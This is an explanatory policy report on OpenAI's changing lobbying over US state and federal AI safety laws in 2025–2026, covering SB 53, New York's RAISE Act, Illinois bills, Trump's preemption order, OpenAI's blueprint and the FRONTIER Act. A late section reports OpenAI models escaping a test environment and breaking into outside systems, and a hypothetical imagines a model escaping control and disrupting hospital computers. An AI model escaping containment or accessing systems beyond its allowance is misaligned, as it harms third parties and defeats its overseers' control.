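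Lehane urged Newsom to exempt smaller developers, although SB 53 was already aimed at companies that train very expensive models. He also warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a state law that critics blame for slowing construction. He wrote that OpenAI would be "excited to consider" being the first to sign a "California Approach" built on his proposal, but he did not promise that it would sign.

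### From SB 53's critic to its admirer

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. OpenAI's public tone then changed quickly. In February 2026, Lehane called the California law and New York's RAISE Act "landmark AI safety legislation" in a Fox News opinion piece, *AI raises the stakes for national security* (2026). By May, he was counting California as an early success for OpenAI's state campaign, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026). In July, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) credited California, New York and Illinois with moving the country toward a common baseline.

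Lehane did not express this support in his letter to Governor Newsom in 2025, while SB 53 was pending. He asked for an alternative that would have let OpenAI avoid the bill's main duties. However, he did not ask Newsom to veto the bill, and he accepted that California would have some requirements for frontier developers, so "opposed" is slightly too strong a word for the letter.

OpenAI had understandable reasons to change its mind. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before the final vote, which made the bill easier to accept. Once the law was in force, OpenAI had to comply with it whatever happened elsewhere, and it stood to gain if other states copied California instead of writing different rules. Rossen's comments on privacy law had already suggested this shift.

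One argument in Lehane's February article does not fit SB 53 well. He wrote that states acting alone are often forced into a "liability-only approach", which punishes companies after harm has occurred, whereas federal testing can prevent harm. But SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety plans in advance, which is a modest preventive measure.

### Trump's executive order

OpenAI wanted companies that tested their models with CAISI to be exempt from state safety rules, and this could have happened in three ways. Congress could have passed a law, as OpenAI proposed in March. A state could have written the exemption into its own statute, as Lehane asked California to do in August. The president could have issued an executive order exempting these companies, which would have been the quickest option but also the weakest, since an order could not override state law by itself.

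A draft of Trump's executive order to preempt state AI regulation leaked on November 20, and the White House then appeared to pause it while Congress again failed to pass a moratorium, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). On December 8, Trump announced on social media that he would sign a "ONE RULE" order that week, and he signed it on December 11.

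The order did not cancel any state law. Skadden's *White House Launches National Framework Seeking To Preempt State AI Regulation* (2025) describes an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws, a federal evaluation of those laws, and work on federal reporting and disclosure standards. The order also directed agencies to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the effort an unlawful attempt to nullify state laws. None of these measures gave special treatment to companies that tested with CAISI.

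Trump also told two of his advisers to draft a federal framework for Congress that would preempt state AI laws. Arroyo, writing for Lawfare, notes that the advisers were not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or states' own purchases of AI. These exceptions came closer than the 2025 moratorium to the division of labor that OpenAI had described. But they applied only to the proposal for Congress and did not stop the task force from suing over state laws on those subjects.

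Three days before Trump signed the order, the National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025) predicted that states challenging it would cite OpenAI's own words as persuasive evidence that a president could not displace state laws alone. In footnote 5 of the March submission, Lehane had acknowledged that preemption would take an act of Congress. The article called this an "admission" by one of the companies that stood to gain most from preemption.

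The footnote is embarrassing for anyone who claims that an order can preempt state law, but it would probably matter little in court. Judges decide for themselves what the Constitution allows, and a company's policy submission does not bind the government. The article was also written in the expectation that the order would itself override state laws. The order Trump signed instead relied on lawsuits and funding conditions, and its request for legislation is consistent with Lehane's footnote.

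The states' better arguments concern what the order did, because both the lawsuits and the funding conditions need a legal basis outside the order. Skadden expected prolonged litigation and uncertainty for businesses, although the policy was meant to spare them from confusing rules. In the meantime, companies had to obey the state laws. Bateman, Leicht and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump's Order Targeting State AI Laws* that the order drew even more attention to Congress, which had by then failed twice in six months to pass a moratorium.

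## 2026: state laws as a route to a federal standard

By 2026 Congress had twice failed to pass a moratorium, and OpenAI turned to state legislatures for the uniform rules it wanted. Lehane explained this strategy, which he called "reverse federalism", in his May interview with Politico. Large states would pass frontier safety laws that mirrored one another and "de facto create a national standard", which Congress could later write into federal law.

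Lehane would have preferred a federal law from the start. But he thought California, New York and Illinois, Democratic states that tend to favor regulation, would clearly pass AI rules whatever OpenAI did, and the open question was "what kind". He paid special attention to governors, and said Newsom and New York's Kathy Hochul were particularly sensitive to the risk that their states would lose some of the AI economy if a law was too strict. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had engineered his decisions.

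The plan was modeled on data privacy, where tech lobbyists secured nearly identical laws in many states while Congress failed to pass a federal one. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways to the industry, particularly because people could not sue over violations. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time, which could help reverse the public's growing opposition to AI. The precedent supports only half of his plan, because the industry got states to copy one another but Congress never turned the matching laws into a national standard.

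Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025 over his work on SB 53, told Politico that the company had consistently worked to weaken SB 53 and SB 1047, and had watered down New York's RAISE Act by pressing Hochul to align it with California's law. The two states' approaches initially differed on definitions, obligations and penalties, according to IAPP. Hochul approved the New York bill in December 2025 only on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment, which became law in March 2026, brought New York into line with California. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes this as harmonizing with existing rules instead of adding to a patchwork. Both descriptions can be right, since a state can match another's law by dropping its own stricter provisions.

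Calvin was pleasantly surprised when OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits. He had expected the company to push for a copy of the California and New York laws, with no audit requirement. He called its earlier lobbying "reactive and haphazard" and thought its approach in Illinois looked more like "a deliberate reset".

### OpenAI's first choice in Illinois

OpenAI had first backed a very different Illinois bill, SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced in February 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). The bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability for the worst harms their models caused. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that these included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, even where a model had helped someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. The protection applied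 only if the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly". A company that carelessly skipped an important test could therefore have avoided liability to the victims if it had not been reckless.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that for highly dangerous activities the company's state of mind typically does not matter, so SB 3444 set the bar "very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill "pretty indefensible". Anthropic opposed it and supported a rival bill on safety plans, incident reports and child protection. OpenAI's spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

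OpenAI endorsed SB 315 about a month later. On June 2, it wrote in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation, that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors". OpenAI could argue that SB 3444 did not give blanket protection, because it excluded reckless conduct. But within two months of defending the bill's liability shield, OpenAI was telling Congress to preserve accountability for severe harms.

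### One incident under three state laws

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, says the three state laws appear coordinated, with shared scope, definitions and core obligations. California's law focuses on transparency, New York's combines incident reporting with an oversight office, and Illinois's adds the audits.

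An example shows how well they fit together. Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, a large developer discovers that one of its frontier models escaped its control and disrupted a hospital's computers. Patients were injured, but the danger has passed. The company would already have published a safety framework, which both California and New York require. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* says New York also requires a transparency report before a developer deploys a frontier model.

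New York's RAISE Act would give the company 72 hours to report the incident, until Thursday, March 4. California's SB 53 would give it 15 days, until March 16. But *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that if the model still posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California would require a report within 24 hours, before New York's deadline.

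Illinois also has reporting requirements, but its main addition would be a yearly independent audit of the company's safety practices, starting in 2028. The auditor could find that the company had not handled the incident as its published framework described.

In this example, the company can obey every state's law without training a different model for each state. Its lawyers would have to track several deadlines and check each law's definitions. Gluck (2026) finds in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that some differences between those two laws could still complicate compliance. That is a modest cost for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The burden is also much smaller than that of the "50 different sets of regulation" that Altman described to the Senate in 2025, although a fourth state could still pass an incompatible law.

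### The June blueprint

OpenAI still wanted Congress to override state law, but on different terms. In the blueprint, OpenAI proposes a comprehensive federal framework built on the three state laws. OpenAI says that once this framework is in place, Congress should preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". These risks include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI that speeds up the development of its own successors.

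This would be a federal ceiling, but only on frontier safety. States could still legislate on other subjects, and OpenAI gives youth protection, energy and the environment, and AI education as examples.

Unlike the March 2025 offer, which was voluntary, the blueprint would require developers to test for severe risks and reduce them, publish safety frameworks, secure their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year. Companies that failed to comply would face "enforceable consequences", which OpenAI does not specify.

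Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would also have to go through its tests before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. Even if it found that a model gave dangerous help with biological weapons, the developer could release the model, provided the developer published the finding and explained its response. OpenAI argues that CAISI has to build its abilities first and that several sources of expertise are better than "a single institutional gatekeeper". The plan goes further than what OpenAI offered in 2025 but falls well short of the licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023.

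The blueprint would also let a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked people or equipment. This rule would protect companies from indefinite delay, but a government could use it to make the mandatory test optional by underfunding CAISI.

In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Zvi Mowshowitz interpreted the new proposal as a trade of safety rules for preemption. He thought it could be the "Minimum Viable Deal" if the details were good.

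Altman took the blueprint to Capitol Hill on June 3 and met House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and leading Democrats. When Semafor asked Senator Cantwell whether Congress could pass something that year, she replied, "It's June." Many Democrats preferred to wait until after the November midterm elections, when they might have more control over the result.

### Two federal bills

The next day Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. For three years, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States would have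 kept their laws on how people use AI.

Trahan's office said that the California, New York and Illinois safety laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. The draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. It would also have preempted a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data, and part of another on watermarks. Neither is a frontier safety law, so the draft would have preempted more than OpenAI had requested two days earlier.

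Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned the current floor into "a federal ceiling". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft was still far narrower than the ten-year moratorium the Senate had rejected.

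OpenAI welcomed the draft but did not endorse it. On July 15, Lehane called it "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions were "worthy of support". He did not comment on the three-year limit. He urged states to keep to safety frameworks with published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits, and warned that going further risked "policy creep". He also argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

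Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. They present it as a single standard that would prevent a patchwork of state laws (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Its preemption covers fewer subjects than the June draft's but has no end date. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says states could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers over catastrophic risk from frontier models. States would keep authority over consumer protection and the protection of minors, according to BillTrack50, and a law on training data would probably survive too.

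Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that this would permanently restrict states. The group also pointed out that preemption would start immediately, while the private organizations meant to check developers' safety work would take years to set up. Even the simpler federal duties would start later than preemption, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give developers at least a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. OpenAI had described preemption as something to add once the federal framework was in place.

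In other ways the bill is tougher than the blueprint. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power OpenAI had not asked for. A developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. The bill also counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt, while SB 53's reporting rule, as Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it, generally requires some injury or damage.

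### Greg Brockman's super PAC

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates). It launched in August 2025, led by Democratic strategist Josh Vlasto and Republican strategist Zac Moffatt. Fortune (2025) reported that it would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Lehane later made the first three states the basis of reverse federalism.

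The super PAC's network wants a national framework that would override state AI rules, Stan reports in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026). By May 2026, the network had spent well over $1 million against Alex Bores, a US House candidate, according to Politico. Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, which Lehane had called landmark legislation in February. He lost his primary. In an article Calvin reposted, Carson argued that the fight had at least made AI safety a more prominent issue, but Adam Kovacevich of the tech industry group Chamber of Progress dismissed this as spin.

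Brockman's donation is not OpenAI's policy, and the company says he gave in a "personal capacity". Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* casts doubt on how separate the two are. Lehane was among those who advised on setting up the super PAC and its affiliates. People in AI policy circles believe he picked Vlasto to co-lead it, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs an affiliated group that does not have to disclose its donors, said four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them".

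Leamer's remark is the most direct evidence that the company paid, but it does not establish this, because he may have used "OpenAI" to mean Brockman. Lehane's role is harder to dismiss, because he was the executive asking states to pass safety laws and had also helped create an organization that spent heavily against the lawmaker who wrote one of them.

### OpenAI asks for stricter rules

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into outside companies' systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, as Tech Policy Press (2026) reported. The following month OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, whose main duties it had tried to avoid a year earlier. In a LinkedIn post, its global affairs team proposed making developers monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.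 The request addressed a gap, because a law that concentrates on injuries and damage can miss a break-in during testing.

Lehane went further on September 9. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. Until then, he wrote, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar". He endorsed four California bills:

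- SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would create registration, independence and transparency rules for AI auditors.
- SB 1119 would require age checks, parental controls and audits for companion chatbots that children use.
- AB 1864 would make companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that produce it, follow federal screening standards.

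OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, and Lehane said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. Eight weeks earlier, he had warned states against policy creep. He tried to reconcile the two positions by writing that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place", and that OpenAI would still rather have Congress require technical assessments. OpenAI endorsed the four bills after they had passed the legislature and were on their way to Newsom, so its support could influence his decision but not what the bills required.

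Lehane also backed independent audits in a frontier safety bill then before the Massachusetts legislature. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act first, Massachusetts would probably lose the power to require them.

Some critics think that stricter rules would benefit OpenAI commercially. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the need for monitoring staff, technology and review committees would raise costs for smaller developers and could form a regulatory "moat" around established companies. He accepted that the safeguards might still be necessary. OpenAI had told Newsom in 2025 that early-stage teams often cannot absorb compliance costs.

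Lehane answered that frontier requirements should apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, not to start-ups and small developers. This addresses much of the objection. SB 53's main duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, and the FRONTIER Act's start at $1 billion in AI development spending over three years and $50 million in revenue. Companies of that size can afford an audit. The objection is stronger for a company that has just crossed a threshold, because monitoring every training run would take a larger share of its budget than of OpenAI's. Start-ups could also be affected if legislators later lowered the thresholds.

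He also argued that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, because frontier labs now largely set their own rules. That may be true of power over safety decisions, but a company that loses some freedom to regulate itself can still gain market share if its competitors struggle to meet the public rules.

### After the midterms

Congress did not act before the elections. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no later action as of September. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that by the end of that month, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the vote was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. If both chambers do not pass the FRONTIER Act before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it to revive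 it.

Democrats won the midterms and will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that Democratic control could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. President Trump can still veto any bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the veto threat favors light-touch legislation, because many members want heavier rules than the administration would accept.

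A compromise would have to settle both how much state law Congress overrides and how strict the federal rules are. Democrats may be less willing to give up state laws for weak federal ones. Representative Ted Lieu of California, who helps shape the party's AI policy, told Semafor in June that states would have to provide guardrails until Congress could. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, two days before the new Congress begins.
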